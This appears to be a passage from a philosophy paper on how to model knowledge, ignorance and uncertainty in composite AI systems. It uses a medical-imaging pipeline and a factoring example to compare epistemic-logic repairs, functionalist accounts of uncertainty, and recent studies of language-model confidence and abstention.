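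Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, start from ignorance instead of knowledge. Their models assign a topic to every statement and specify which topics an agent grasps. An agent is ignorant whether φ if it does not grasp the topic of φ, or if φ is true in some of the worlds it leaves open and false in others. Kubyshkina and Petrolo adapt an example from Robert Stalnaker. King William III of England knew that England could avoid a war with France. This is logically equivalent to "England could avoid a war with France, and it either could or could not avoid a nuclear war with France." But William had no concept of nuclear war, so he was ignorant whether the longer statement was true.

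Kubyshkina and Petrolo show that an agent of this kind can be ignorant of a logical truth, and can be ignorant of one of two equivalent statements but not the other. The agent can also be ignorant of a consequence of something it is not ignorant of, but this does not depend on grasping, and the older logics of ignorance, which have no topics, already allow it. For example, someone who knows that a contradiction is false is not ignorant of whether it is true, yet a contradiction implies every statement, including ones the person is ignorant of.

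Under this definition, the record reader in the medical system is ignorant of whether there is a shadow, because it grasps nothing about scans. As we saw, Rosa would not call it uncertain about this. Ignorance is therefore different from uncertainty when it comes from not grasping a topic, but quite close to it when it comes from possible worlds that differ on the answer.

The definition does not help with the factoring example. Under it, a component that grasps multiplication cannot be ignorant of whether 17 × 23 equals 391, since this is true in every possible world. The definition also gives an odd result when two components contradict each other. Together they leave no world open, so the answer to a question cannot differ between open worlds, and the pair counts as not ignorant about any question it grasps.

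### Impossible worlds

A more direct repair is to let the worlds an agent leaves open include some that could not exist. The laws of logic need not hold at these impossible worlds. The modeller simply lists which statements are true at each one, and the list may include both φ and its negation, or neither. An agent knows φ if φ is true in all the worlds it leaves open, both possible and impossible. Halpern and Pucella trace this formal approach to the logician Veikko Rantala. Hintikka argued in 1975 that a class of models Rantala had constructed could serve as the impossible worlds.

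This describes the factoring example well. Before the checker multiplies, it leaves open an impossible world in which 17 × 23 is not 391, and the multiplication rules that world out. The checker learns by excluding alternatives, as it would when learning about a scan. It can also change its credence, giving the impossible world a probability of 0.5 at first and 0 after multiplying. Logical induction, a method for assigning credences to unproved statements, serves a similar purpose.

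Impossible worlds can also prevent two components that contradict each other from jointly believing everything. Suppose that the image model and the record reader both leave open an impossible world in which there is a shadow and there is no shadow, and 391 is not prime. This world survives the intersection, so the pair has distributed belief in *s* and in not-*s*, but not in the claim that 391 is prime. This works only if the model includes such a world and both components leave it open. Otherwise, the intersection is still empty.

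The main drawback is that we have to choose the impossible worlds. Halpern and Pucella find that philosophers have argued a lot about whether such worlds exist in any sense, but much less about how to generate them for a given application. If every list of statements counts as a world, the model imposes almost no logic on the agent. Credences also lose most of their structure, since the probabilities of φ and its negation may add up to more or less than 1.

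Elga and Rayo show that requiring an agent to respect only the obvious steps of reasoning does not work for a single set of credences. A set of credences respects the step from A to B if it gives B at least as much credence as A. Suppose that A₁ obviously implies A₂, A₂ obviously implies A₃, and so on up to Aₙ. If the agent respects every step, its credence never falls along the chain, so it is at least as high in Aₙ as in A₁. The agent therefore respects the step from A₁ to Aₙ, even though that step may be far from obvious.

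Such a chain can be short, as in multiplication. Since 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 3 is 51, and 340 + 51 is 391, the world that the checker rules out has to violate one of these facts or the rule for combining them. A component that would accept every step at once could not leave that world open. Elga and Rayo mention earlier versions of the argument by Jago and Bjerring, among others. They also mention a response that keeps a single set of credences and restricts how they may change over time instead of what they may be at one moment.

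### What a procedure can answer

*Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern, Moses and Vardi, 1994) proposes that what an agent knows should depend on what it can compute. It splits the agent's local state into data and an algorithm. The algorithm takes a statement and the data as input and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent has algorithmic knowledge of the statement if and only if the algorithm returns "Yes". "No" means that the agent doesn't know the statement, and "?" means that it cannot work out whether it does.

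The algorithm may give wrong answers, in which case the agent's "knowledge" is really belief. Halpern and colleagues call an algorithm sound if it returns "Yes" only for statements that the agent implicitly knows, and "No" only for statements it does not implicitly know. Soundness does not require much intelligence, since an algorithm that always returns "?" is sound.

In the factoring example, this definition separates two achievements that are easy to confuse. Suppose that the proposer guesses factors and cannot multiply, and that the checker can multiply but has no way of searching for factors:

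| Statement | Proposer alone | Checker alone | Checker after the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 23 = 391 | ? | Yes | Yes |
| 391 is not prime | ? | ? | Yes |

The checker has algorithmic knowledge of the product even before it receives anything from the proposer, because it would return "Yes" if queried. The proposer supplies the right query, which the checker lacks. The system then knows that 391 is not prime, which neither component knew alone.

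The system has this knowledge only if its algorithm includes the exchange. Halpern and colleagues insist that an agent must actually have its algorithm. For any statement, either an algorithm that always returns "Yes" or one that always returns "No" gives the right answer, and it would be absurd to credit the agent with the answer because one of them happens to be right. Likewise, the controller must contain the routine that connects the proposer to the checker, and it is not enough that someone could connect them.

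Components that contradict each other cause little difficulty here. If the image model returns "Yes" for *s* and the record reader returns "Yes" for not-*s*, at least one of them is unsound. The controller can follow the image model, return "?" until a human has looked at the scan, or handle the conflict badly. None of these responses commits it to returning "Yes" for every other statement.

The definition also fits the way engineers talk about acknowledgements, because they have in mind a particular test that the sender can carry out. Sometimes a sender could infer that its message has arrived before any acknowledgement comes, for instance because a third machine sends something it could have sent only if the message had arrived. Halpern and colleagues observe that the program would usually not try to detect this, and would go on sending until the acknowledgement arrived. Likewise, a program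 can follow the rule that the controller should report a harmless shadow if it knows *h* only if the program has a procedure that tests for *h*.

Encryption can leave an agent with implicit knowledge of a fact but no algorithmic knowledge of it. If the record reader encrypts its finding about the scar before sending it, the message still contains all the information, so a controller without the key implicitly knows *r* but has no practical way to use it. A hospital encrypts its records to keep certain programs from obtaining algorithmic knowledge, and it does not matter much what those programs know implicitly.

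If we place no conditions on the algorithms, algorithmic knowledge has no interesting logical properties of its own, so we cannot prove much about it in general. We must also decide how long the algorithm may run. Halpern and colleagues require it to finish within one round, a unit of time the modeller chooses, and they spread longer computations over several rounds. A system might therefore know something if a round lasts a minute but not if it lasts a second.

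Other proposals make these limits part of the model. In a step logic by Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis, which Halpern and colleagues treat as a special case, an agent makes a limited number of inferences at each moment. A controller that starts with *s*, *r* and the rule that *s* and *r* together imply *h* does not know *h* at first, but knows it one step later. In *Knowledge on a Budget*, Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues (2026) attach to each piece of evidence the budgets of time, memory or energy sufficient to observe it. Their logic can distinguish what an agent could observe in principle from what it can observe within its budget. When a composite system pays for each call to a large model, this difference often determines whether it makes the call.

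Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, apply a restriction of this kind to people who supervise machines. They assume that the operator can draw only a small set of conclusions and make a limited number of inferences at a given moment. A driver who sees a speed limit of 25 and a speedometer reading of 40 can conclude that she may get a ticket, but we should not assume that she can follow a long chain of such inferences in an emergency. They require the operator's knowledge to be sound, and sufficient for her to recognise whenever the machine is doing something it should not. A hospital could apply the same standard to the doctor who reads the system's report by asking whether she can tell from it, in a step or two, that the image model's output conflicts with the file.

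An agent's algorithm might also explain where its awareness comes from. Halpern and colleagues suggest that an agent is aware of a statement if its algorithm returns "Yes" or "No" for it. If the algorithm is sound, algorithmic knowledge is exactly what Fagin and Halpern had called explicit knowledge. The suggestion also makes the doubt about introspection more precise. An agent always implicitly knows whether it has algorithmic knowledge of φ, because its local state determines this, but its algorithm may well return "?" when asked whether it has that knowledge.

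### Evidence and justification

Sometimes an agent fails to know something because it cannot tell what its evidence means, not because the reasoning is hard. Bjorndahl and Özgün (2019), in *Uncertainty About Evidence*, model this by letting the same piece of evidence rule out different worlds depending on which world is actual. In a given world, the evidence entails φ if φ is true in every world the evidence leaves open there. The agent knows φ only if the evidence, however interpreted, entails φ.

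Their main example is a clock seen from a distance. You can tell that the minute hand is somewhere on the right-hand side, but you are not sure how accurate your eyesight is. If the hand is at *c* minutes past the hour, your impression in fact guarantees that it lies between *c*/2 and (*c* + 30)/2. When the hand is at 15, the guaranteed interval runs from 7.5 to 22.5, so your evidence rules out 6 minutes past. But your evidence also allows that the hand is at 8, in which case the interval would run from 4 to 19, which includes 6. So although your evidence rules out 6 minutes past, it leaves open the possibility that it doesn't.

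The controller is in a similar position when it receives the output 0.85. Suppose that with the old scanner, the image model gives 0.85 only to scans that show a shadow, but with the new one it sometimes gives 0.85 to a smudge. If the hospital is still using the old scanner, the output entails *s*. But a controller that has no information about the scanner does not know *s*, because *s* does not follow under both interpretations of the output. The controller cannot extract all the information the number carries, however much it calculates.

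Evidence in these models never rules out the actual world, so any two pieces of evidence leave at least that world open. If the image model's output is evidence for a shadow, the outdated note in the file cannot be evidence that there is none. It is at most evidence that someone once wrote the note. This restriction on evidence does not account for components that misinterpret their evidence and come to believe falsehoods. It also does not solve the factoring example. The evidence still entails everything that follows from what it entails, and an agent still knows everything that follows from what it knows, so every component knows that 17 × 23 equals 391.

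Justification logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions as an addition to epistemic logic, records a reason for each known statement. If *t* justifies "φ implies ψ" and *u* justifies φ, then the combination of *t* and *u* justifies ψ. In a composite system, such a record shows that the conclusion *h* rests on one finding from the image model and one from the record reader. If those components had contradicted each other, the record would show which conclusions depended on each. But an agent that may use justifications of any length can build one for every theorem. To avoid logical omniscience, we have to limit their length, much as we would limit an algorithm's running time.

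### Fragmentation

David Lewis (1982) and Stalnaker (1984) suggested that one person can have several separate bodies of belief and use them for different purposes, a view now called fragmentation. (Joshua Habgood-Coote's "Fragmented Knowledge" is about a different idea, which concerns groups.) Elga and Rayo turn this view into a theory of decision. They represent an agent by an access table, which pairs each type of choice situation the agent may face with a set of credences. Each set is coherent, and the agent maximises expected utility using the set for its present situation.

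In "Fragmentation and Information Access", Elga and Rayo argue that to predict what people will do, we need to know what information they can access for each purpose. Their example is a crossword puzzle that asks for an English word ending in *mt*. Two people both know the word *dreamt* and how to spell it. One fills it in at once. The other can't think of an answer, although he would say yes if someone asked whether *dreamt* is an English word that ends in *mt*. Both have the information, but only one can use it to solve the puzzle.

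A single person now looks much like a composite system. We can write an access table for the medical system at the stage when both detectors have their findings and neither has sent anything:

| Situation | Information that the system can use |
|---|---|
| A doctor asks what the scan shows, and the controller passes the question to the image model | there is a shadow |
| A doctor asks about the patient's history, and the controller passes the question to the record reader | there is a scar |
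| The controller decides whether the report should ask for a follow-up | neither finding |

If the record reader believed the outdated note, the table would contain *s* in one row and not-*s* in another. We would not have to intersect the rows, so the contradiction would not imply that the system believes everything. The system would tell a doctor who asked about the image that the scan shows a shadow, and tell another who asked about the file that the scan is clear. Stalnaker held that an agent's actions can all be rational even if no single picture of the world guides them all, because each action may fit its own coherent picture. Even if the system's actions are rational in this sense, a patient's treatment could still depend on which question the doctor asks.

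Fragmentation alone does not solve the factoring example. Elga and Rayo's credences apply to sets of possible worlds, so every row of every table gives credence 1 to 17 × 23 = 391. They avoid this problem in the crossword by treating the missing information as linguistic: *dreamt* is a word with a certain spelling, which is not true in every world. They count a factoring example of Stalnaker's as a similar case, and we could likewise say that the checker learns that the string "17 × 23 = 391" expresses a truth. But the rules for numerals already determine which strings express truths, so a row that contains all the rules also contains the result. The rules would have to be spread over several rows, with separate situations for the questions about 17 × 20 and 340 + 51.

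Elga and Rayo acknowledge that a table with too many rows could become a mere list of what the agent would do in each situation, which would explain nothing. They want the situations to be fine-grained enough to capture the agent's rational behaviour but coarse enough to describe it systematically. They also require that when an agent's attention shifts, the next batch of obvious logical information becomes available. An agent can then reason its way to a result that was not obvious and use expected utility to decide what to think about next. It can therefore be rational for Watson to read the note, or for a controller to spend resources on a checker.

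The resemblance between fragments and components has limits. Elga and Rayo leave open whether fragments correspond to separate mechanisms in the mind, whereas the components of a composite system are separate programs. One language model can have several fragments, like the version of Llama 3 that contradicted itself about platypuses. Two components that always exchange their results before the system acts may form only one fragment.

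*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from another explanation of our limited access to information, which appeals to how we process our representations. The medical system shows why we need both. Before the detectors share their findings, the findings are in separate places, and a message would bring them together. Once both are in the controller's memory, they are no longer separated, but the controller still has to process them by running the rule.

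### Information carried and information used

There is still a good case for the idealisation. As Schwarz reports, Stalnaker has emphasised that we should be clear about what the data are. They are things like the sentence "I don't know the twelfth digit of pi" or a bad move in chess. That our credence in some necessary truth is less than 1 is not itself a datum, because "credence" is a theoretical term. The data may show that someone cannot use a piece of information for a certain purpose, but this is compatible with the person having it. In the factoring system, the datum is that the checker starts to answer "Yes" when asked whether 391 is composite. We can choose to describe this as new information or as better access to old information.

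Halpern and colleagues defend their earlier models on related grounds. The models have proved useful for analysing distributed systems, although nobody assumes that the components compute the knowledge ascribed to them or could answer questions about it. Wang (2016) argues similarly in *Beyond knowing that* that although philosophers still dispute the axioms of epistemic logic, its underlying notion of knowledge is flexible enough to handle uncertainty in many fields.

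This defence works as long as we use the models to describe the information a system carries, without expecting the system to use all of it. The difference between carrying information and using it does not matter for some questions about composite systems, most importantly whether a system lacks the information for a conclusion. If a component's state leaves *h* open, no sound algorithm can return "Yes" for *h* in that state, however powerful it is. An engineer who finds that the controller's state is compatible with a harmful shadow can stop looking for a cleverer program and send the controller more information.

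The idealisation also does no harm when the reasoning required is short and the designer has made sure that the component carries it out. The step from *s* and *r* to *h* is an example. If the controller has a working rule for this step and the detectors are reliable, we can use possible worlds to work out which messages have to arrive before the report may call the shadow harmless. We can also use them to work out whether a lost message or an acknowledgement leaves a component in doubt, since that depends on what has reached the component and hardly at all on how well it reasons.

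We cannot use the plain model to decide whether a verifier is worth using, whether encryption keeps a record private, or whether a network will notice its own ignorance, so we need one of the repairs for such questions. Algorithmic knowledge seems the best choice for verifiers and encryption, because we can often say what the components can compute. Impossible worlds are better for describing a component's credence in a result it has not yet checked. If components contradict each other, fragmentation describes what the system currently does, but it does not help the designer decide which of them the system should trust.

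## Uncertainty as a state that plays a role in the whole system

We can use possible-worlds logic and its repairs to work out which questions a system's information leaves open. Whether the system itself treats a question as open is a separate matter. Rosa explains this subjective uncertainty using functionalism, the view that a mental state's causes and effects determine what kind of state it is. Someone who is uncertain whether it will rain tends to say "most likely" instead of saying flatly that it will, and hesitates over decisions that depend on the weather. A machine's state is uncertainty if it has effects of this sort in the machine. A programmer does not make a stored number into uncertainty merely by naming it "probability".

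Functionalism settles little until someone specifies which effects a state must have, as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out for belief and desire. Agents built on language models can have beliefs if a belief's role consists only of dispositions to behave and reason in certain ways, but they may not if it also requires internal workings like those of humans. Rosa counts both a state's effects inside the system, such as further inferences, and its effects on what the system does. A state that has only some of these effects is hard to classify.

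Human hearing seems to fit the functional account well. *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments* describes models that estimate a sound's location or pitch and also output how uncertain the estimate is. When people bet on their own judgements of sounds, their bets closely tracked the models' uncertainty. If the models resemble human hearing, one part of a listener has a state of uncertainty that makes the whole person bet less.

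### Probabilities and open questions

Rosa begins with symbolic systems, which store formulas and derive new ones by rules. A symbolic system for diagnosis might store the formula *D*(*a*), which means that patient *a* has disease *D*, together with a number from 0 to 1. If the number is neither 0 nor 1 and affects the system's reasoning in the right way, the system has probabilistic uncertainty about the diagnosis.

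The system can also store a question. Suppose it receives ?*D*(*a*), "Does patient *a* have disease *D*?", and searches its knowledge base for premises from which it can derive either answer. If it finds none and adds the question to its model of the world, it has what Rosa calls categorical uncertainty, even if it cannot handle probabilities.

Categorical uncertainty is an interrogative attitude, meaning its content is a question rather than a proposition. Rosa gives the human example of Maria, whose uncertainty about the planets consists in holding a question open. You can wonder how many moons Neptune has without assigning a probability to any number, so it is at least plausible that such an attitude is not a credence.

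In the medical system, a doctor may ask whether the shadow is harmless (*h*) when only *s* has reached the controller. Neither *h* nor its negation follows from *s*. If the controller keeps the question in memory, and the report therefore includes a request for a follow-up, the system is uncertain about *h* even though no component has assigned *h* a probability. If the controller returns an error code and discards the question, the system has failed to answer but has not become uncertain about *h*.

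Both kinds of uncertainty can be explicit or implicit. Suppose a system gives *p* a probability of 0.9 and *q* a probability of 0.8, and treats them as independent. Once it has calculated 0.72 for "*p* and *q*", it is explicitly uncertain about the conjunction. Before that it was implicitly uncertain, because it could have done the calculation without new information. Rosa adds that the calculation does not have to follow the laws of probability.

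A system can be explicitly uncertain about a question while implicitly having the answer. If the controller has *s*, *r* and the rule that they imply *h*, it is explicitly uncertain about *h* between receiving the doctor's question and applying the rule. It implicitly has the answer during that interval because it can derive *h* without new information or a new piece of program. Possible-worlds logic cannot describe this interval.

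The distinction helps less with hard problems such as factoring. Rosa's condition sets no time limit, so a program that can try every possible divisor implicitly has the factors of any number, even if the search would take longer than anyone can wait. This objection is not in his paper, and he could answer it by adding a time limit, as Halpern and colleagues do for algorithmic knowledge.

### Uncertainty in the weights and in the output

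A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the strengths of the connections between its units. Rosa's mammal network can be uncertain whether all bears are mammals because of how training has set its weights as a whole. He calls this a distributive realisation of uncertainty.

To be uncertain whether all bears are mammals, the network must be able to withhold an answer. If its only outputs are 1 for "mammal" and 0 for "not a mammal", it gives a verdict on every animal it can classify, so it needs a third value or a second output unit. It must also class some bears as mammals and give no verdict on the rest. If it recognises even one animal as a bear and classes that animal as a non-mammal, it holds that not all bears are mammals, which is an error rather than uncertainty.

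Rosa holds that this uncertainty has the right effects within the network, because being uncertain about bears in general causes the network to be uncertain about particular bears. He explains in a footnote that a network disposed to class every bear as a mammal would not be uncertain about the general question, so an uncertain network must lack that disposition. But the relation between the two uncertainties may not be causal, because it looks like a connection between two descriptions of the same weights. A functionalist could reply that the weights cause the individual outputs, and that this is enough causation.

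Uncertainty in a single output works differently. A network that identifies animals may have one output unit for each kind and, for a given picture, output 0.2 for "bear", 0.1 for "zebra" and so on. An output can also be a code for a question. Rosa calls these realisations of uncertainty point-wise. The network doesn't use its own final output, so the output has effects only if the network belongs to a larger system.

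Some effects of an output are not effects of uncertainty. During training, a learning algorithm compares each output with the correct answer and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It applies the same procedure to outputs of 0.99 and 0.60, so the 0.60 does not function as a doubt in training. The image model's 0.85 is a point-wise output too. On Rosa's account, we have to look at what the controller does with this number before we can call it a state of uncertainty.

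### Level splits

We can interpret a system at two levels. At the cognitive level, we ascribe uncertainty to it based on its program and internal computations. At the behavioural level, we use only its observable inputs and outputs, much as in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. We can reach different conclusions at the two levels.

Rosa imagines a symbolic system that stores a probability of 0.96 for the claim that Quentin will make a new movie. The system reports probabilities up to 0.95, but it states any claim with a higher probability in plain English without qualification, so it tells its user that Quentin will make a new movie. The system seems uncertain at the cognitive level but certain at the behavioural level.

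The split in the medical system affects its internal reasoning as well as the report, because once the controller has recorded *s* without its probability, the system uses *s* as a premise in both. Any uncertainty about *s* stays in the image model and doesn't reach the rest of the system.

Rosa considers two solutions. On the First Solution, the component's state is not uncertainty, because it lacks the effects of uncertainty in the larger system. On the Second Solution, the component's state is uncertainty, and the whole system is uncertain too but fails to respond to that uncertainty. Rosa mentions a third reading, on which the component is uncertain and the whole is not, when he discusses networks inside larger systems, but he does not pursue it when he weighs the solutions.

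| Reading | Is the image model uncertain about *s*? | Is the system uncertain about *s*? |
|---|---|---|
| First Solution | no | no |
| Second Solution | yes | yes, but it disregards its uncertainty |
| Uncertainty in the component only | yes | no |

The best argument for the Second Solution is that it lets us criticise the system for disregarding its own doubt. Suppose a doctor operates because of the report and finds no shadow, and an investigator then discovers the 0.85. The investigator will want to say that the system had a doubt and suppressed it, which is a different fault from never having had one. We judge people the same way when they sign a form despite misgivings. Rosa accepts that we seem entitled to make this criticism, and that losing it is a disadvantage of the First Solution.

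He has two arguments against the Second Solution. In the first, two components address the same question and the controller gives priority to one of them. Suppose the hospital adds a second, better image model, which the controller follows whenever the two disagree. The old model outputs 0.85 for a shadow and the new one outputs 1. The old model seems uncertain, but the whole system does not. If the system inherits the old model's uncertainty when that model works alone, a defender of the Second Solution has to explain why it doesn't do so here.

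The other argument concerns a network that predicts rain. The total input to its output unit registers the probability of rain, and the unit outputs 1 ("rain") if the input is 0.6 or more and 0 otherwise. It seems natural to say that the network is certain of rain when it should not be, and the Second Solution is consistent with this. But the network uses a threshold to turn a probability into a flat answer, exactly as the controller does. The Second Solution therefore again needs a criterion for when a whole inherits the uncertainty of a part, to explain why the medical system disregards its own uncertainty and the network does not. The First Solution needs no such criterion because it attributes uncertainty to neither system, and Rosa prefers it as the simpler view.

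Defenders of the Second Solution could try to supply the criterion by saying that a system inherits a component's uncertainty unless something else in the system justifies overriding it. Rosa does not consider this reply. It gives the right result for the two image models, since the better model would justify overriding the old one, while the controller's threshold would not be a reason to override anything. But to apply the criterion, we have to ask whether the system's total information supports the answer it adopts, which is already the question of epistemic uncertainty. The criterion seems to work only by making inherited uncertainty a matter of what the information supports, and a functionalist has no reason to call that a state of the system.

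### Calling the system overconfident

Even if a system has no doubt to disregard, we can still make most criticisms of overconfidence by appealing to epistemic uncertainty. The rain network's output does not reflect the epistemic uncertainty of rain, and the controller records *s* although an output of 0.85 leaves open whether *s* is true. We can make both criticisms without ascribing subjective uncertainty to anything.

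The investigator's distinction also holds in another form. A second system might have a badly trained image model that outputs 1 for the same blurred scan. Both this system and the hospital's report a shadow with too much confidence. An engineer can repair the hospital's system by changing the controller's threshold, because a component has already produced the warning, but she has to retrain the image model in the second system. She can describe this difference by saying that the hospital's controller discards useful information, whether or not that information was a doubt.

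However, epistemic uncertainty is not always the reason to avoid recording *s* as fact. As we saw, if the image model's state still contains the scan, the system's information settles *s* by the possible-worlds definition, whatever the output, so the system is not epistemically uncertain. On the First Solution, it is not subjectively uncertain either. Recording *s* as fact after an output of 0.85 is still a bad idea. Rosa does not discuss this case, which arises from combining his view with that definition.

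We can criticise the controller's rule for its results. Suppose the image model is well calibrated, meaning that 85% of the scans that receive 0.85 do show a shadow. About 15 of every 100 entries the controller makes after such an output will then be false. Machine-learning researchers usually call a system overconfident, roughly, when its confidence is higher than its rate of success. The charge of overconfidence in this sense even favours the First Solution. If the system as a whole is certain of *s* and right 85% of the time, it is overconfident. If its real confidence is 0.85, as the Second Solution suggests, its confidence matches its rate of success, and its fault is that it acts against that confidence.

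### The component considered alone

On a strict reading of the First Solution, the image model is not uncertain even when we consider it alone, because it does nothing with its output. We would then have to drop the assumption that 0.85 is its credence. The same model may run in another hospital, where the controller sends every scan with an output below 0.90 to a radiologist. There, 0.85 is a state of uncertainty, even though the network, the scan and the number are the same in both hospitals.

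A functionalist can accept this result, since what something is often depends on its surroundings. A slip of paper with a cross on it is a ballot only if someone is holding an election. The human case also offers some support. *Perception is rich and probabilistic* reports that neurons throughout the visual system respond in a graded, probabilistic way, although we intuitively expect either to see a star or not to see it. Few of us would say that a man doubts whether he is looking at a star merely because his neurons respond this way. But the article also cites evidence that such activity correlates with the confidence people report, so the division between part and whole may not be sharp.

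The strict reading is less convincing for components that do more than output a number. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model's internal confidence affects its decision to answer or abstain. They gave Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. They took the difference between the model's average internal activity on high-confidence questions and its average on low-confidence questions. Then they added this difference to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model answered 500 other questions.

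The model abstained on 66.5% of the questions when the researchers pushed it as far as they could towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when they pushed it equally far towards high confidence. A functionalist should want this kind of evidence, because it comes from changing the state and observing what follows.

It is less certain which state they changed. They chose the high-confidence questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so the difference may partly represent a tendency to abstain. In their analysis, about two thirds of the effect came from confidence shifting from abstaining to the real answers. But that measure includes the probability of the abstaining option, so it cannot fully separate doubt about an answer from readiness to abstain.

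Even so, a language model can plausibly contain a state that has the effects of uncertainty within that model. Suppose such a state leads the medical system's language model to write "there may be a shadow", but the controller deletes every "may" before the report reaches the doctor. The whole system then speaks and acts as if it were certain. It would be odd to say that no part of it was ever uncertain, because the language model hedged, and hedging is one of Rosa's own examples of what uncertainty does.

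This is a reason to take up the reading that Rosa leaves aside, on which we judge a state's role separately for each system that contains it. The language model is uncertain if the state makes it hedge, and the medical system is uncertain if the state affects what the system does. Neither of Rosa's arguments against the Second Solution applies, because on this reading a system is never uncertain just because one of its parts is. When the controller follows the better of two components, the other component may be uncertain while the system is not. The image model remains a marginal case, since its 0.85 has no further effects inside that model.

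The drawback is that we have to decide which parts of a system are themselves systems. This is easier for composite systems than for brains, because engineers build the components as separate programs. But even a single network may contain circuits whose results don't reach other circuits, and there seems to be no obvious point at which to stop dividing it into smaller systems.

### States that affect some decisions and not others

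So far the controller has discarded the image model's output. Suppose instead that it keeps the number, still states *s* without qualification in the report, and every night picks the ten scans with the lowest outputs for a radiologist to check again. The 0.85 now makes the system look for more evidence, as uncertainty should, but doesn't make it qualify its statement of *s*.

Rosa's Quentin case has the same structure. The system still has a probability of 0.96 in its model of the world that Quentin will make the movie. We can extend Rosa's example by adding a probability of 0.9 that the movie will reach cinemas if Quentin makes it. The system will then calculate about 0.86 for the claim that he makes it and it reaches cinemas, and because this is below 0.95, it will report the claim as a probability. The 0.96 has no effect on the sentence saying that Quentin will make the movie, but it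 helps produce the hedge in the sentence about cinemas. Rosa favours saying that there is no uncertainty at any level in such a case, but that seems wrong once we consider more than one output.

A single unhedged action is also weak evidence of certainty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a scoring rule that explains why. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and abstaining earns nothing. An agent with credence *c* in its answer expects to score *c* − (1 − *c*)λ by answering, so it expects to do at least as well as abstaining exactly when *c* is at least λ/(1 + λ).

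If a false entry is four times as bad as a true one is good, λ is 4 and the threshold is 0.80, the same as the controller's. An agent that is 85% confident of *s* should then record *s*, even though it knows it is not certain. If the penalty rises to 100, the threshold rises to about 0.99, and this agent should hold back, while a certain agent should still record *s*. A controller that has stored *s* without its probability can no longer hold back when the penalty rises. The fault in the medical system is therefore more that it discards the probability than that it has a threshold.

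Wang and colleagues tested whether language models adjust in this way. They gave the models difficult questions, told them the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100, and asked them to decide whether to answer and to estimate their confidence. The models stated confidence well below certainty on many questions, but neither their confidence nor their willingness to answer changed much as the penalty rose. On an especially hard set of exam questions, GPT-5-nano, one of OpenAI's smaller models, stated an average confidence of about 0.51 when the penalty was 10 or more. It should have answered only when its confidence was about 0.91 or higher, but its decisions agreed with the rule just 19% of the time.

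The researchers then used the rule to determine, from each model's stated confidence, whether to give an answer. GPT-5-nano's average score, scaled by the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost zero. Never answering scores zero, so the rule seems to have helped mainly by preventing answers. A language model together with a small program that applies the rule is a composite system, and the model's stated confidence now determines whether the system answers. On the functional account, adding a component can therefore turn a report of uncertainty into uncertainty about what to do. This reverses the level split, because the whole system acts on a doubt that the language model alone does not act on.

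Kumaran and colleagues also varied an instructed threshold, but they found that models used their confidence to apply it. Their prompts stated the threshold as a level of confidence, whereas Wang and colleagues stated a penalty from which a model would have to work out the threshold. The two teams also tested different models, all of which newer ones have since overtaken. A model's confidence may guide its decisions under one kind of instruction and not under another.

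One model can have several confidence signals with different roles. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), language models answered a question and rated their confidence, and only later learned that they could withhold the answer from the user. The study also measured confidence from the probabilities that the models gave to the answer options. In models that answer without a long reasoning step, stated confidence predicted whether the model would withhold its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the median advantage was 0.13 when the models rated their confidence using ten verbal categories. The same advantage was 0.02 for the option probabilities, which predicted correctness better than stated confidence did.

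The stated confidence better expresses uncertainty if uncertainty is whatever makes a system hold back, while the option probabilities better express it if it is whatever responds to the strength of the evidence. Kumaran suggests that the stated confidence and the later decision both reflect a shared internal state, and does not claim that stating a confidence causes the decision. A functionalist normally requires a state of uncertainty to have both suitable causes and suitable effects, and these results leave open whether any single state in such a model has both.

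It therefore seems best to say for which purpose a system is uncertain. The hospital's system is uncertain about *s* for the purpose of choosing which scans to recheck, but certain of it for the purpose of writing the report. An access table like those Elga and Rayo use for information could record this, with a credence in *s* for each situation. If we need one verdict for the whole system, the decisions that matter most to the user should probably carry the most weight. For the doctor, these are how to word the report and whether to recommend a follow-up.

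### Finding attitudes in a system's internals

To apply the functional account, researchers have to find the relevant states. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes a research programme for finding them by interpreting a system's mechanisms in terms of propositional attitudes, such as beliefs, goals and credences. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough, because a language model in which "shadow" and "harmless" are active may be concluding that the shadow is harmless, denying it, or merely considering it.

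The long-term aim is thought logging, in which a second system lists a machine's attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. A system may have infinitely many attitudes, since anyone who believes *p* arguably believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, so Chalmers suggests restricting the log to attitudes that are active at the time, or to the most important ones. Most of Rosa's explicit attitudes would appear in such a log, but his implicit ones would not. An open question would need its own type of entry, which Chalmers's framework could accommodate because it allows attitudes to things other than traditional propositions.

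Theories of what a state represents mostly appeal to information or to use. According to an information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under suitable conditions. According to a use principle, it represents what the processing and behaviour it drives are directed at. Chalmers observes that theorists increasingly combine the two. The two principles give different results in level splits. The 0.85 correlates with a shadow that is probably there, but the controller uses it as it would use a 1. A log based on information would record a credence of 0.85, while one based on use would record an unqualified judgement that there is a shadow.

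Some current methods identify a model's "beliefs" by what it uses to produce its answers. In causal tracing, for example, researchers garble part of a language model's input, such as "The Eiffel Tower", and then restore the original activity one layer at a time to see which layers bring back the answer "Paris". They can also edit the layer with the largest effect, after which the model's output places the tower in Rome and includes advice to fly there. The edited "belief" is fragile, because when a prompt starts from Rome and asks for its tower, the model does not produce "the Eiffel Tower".

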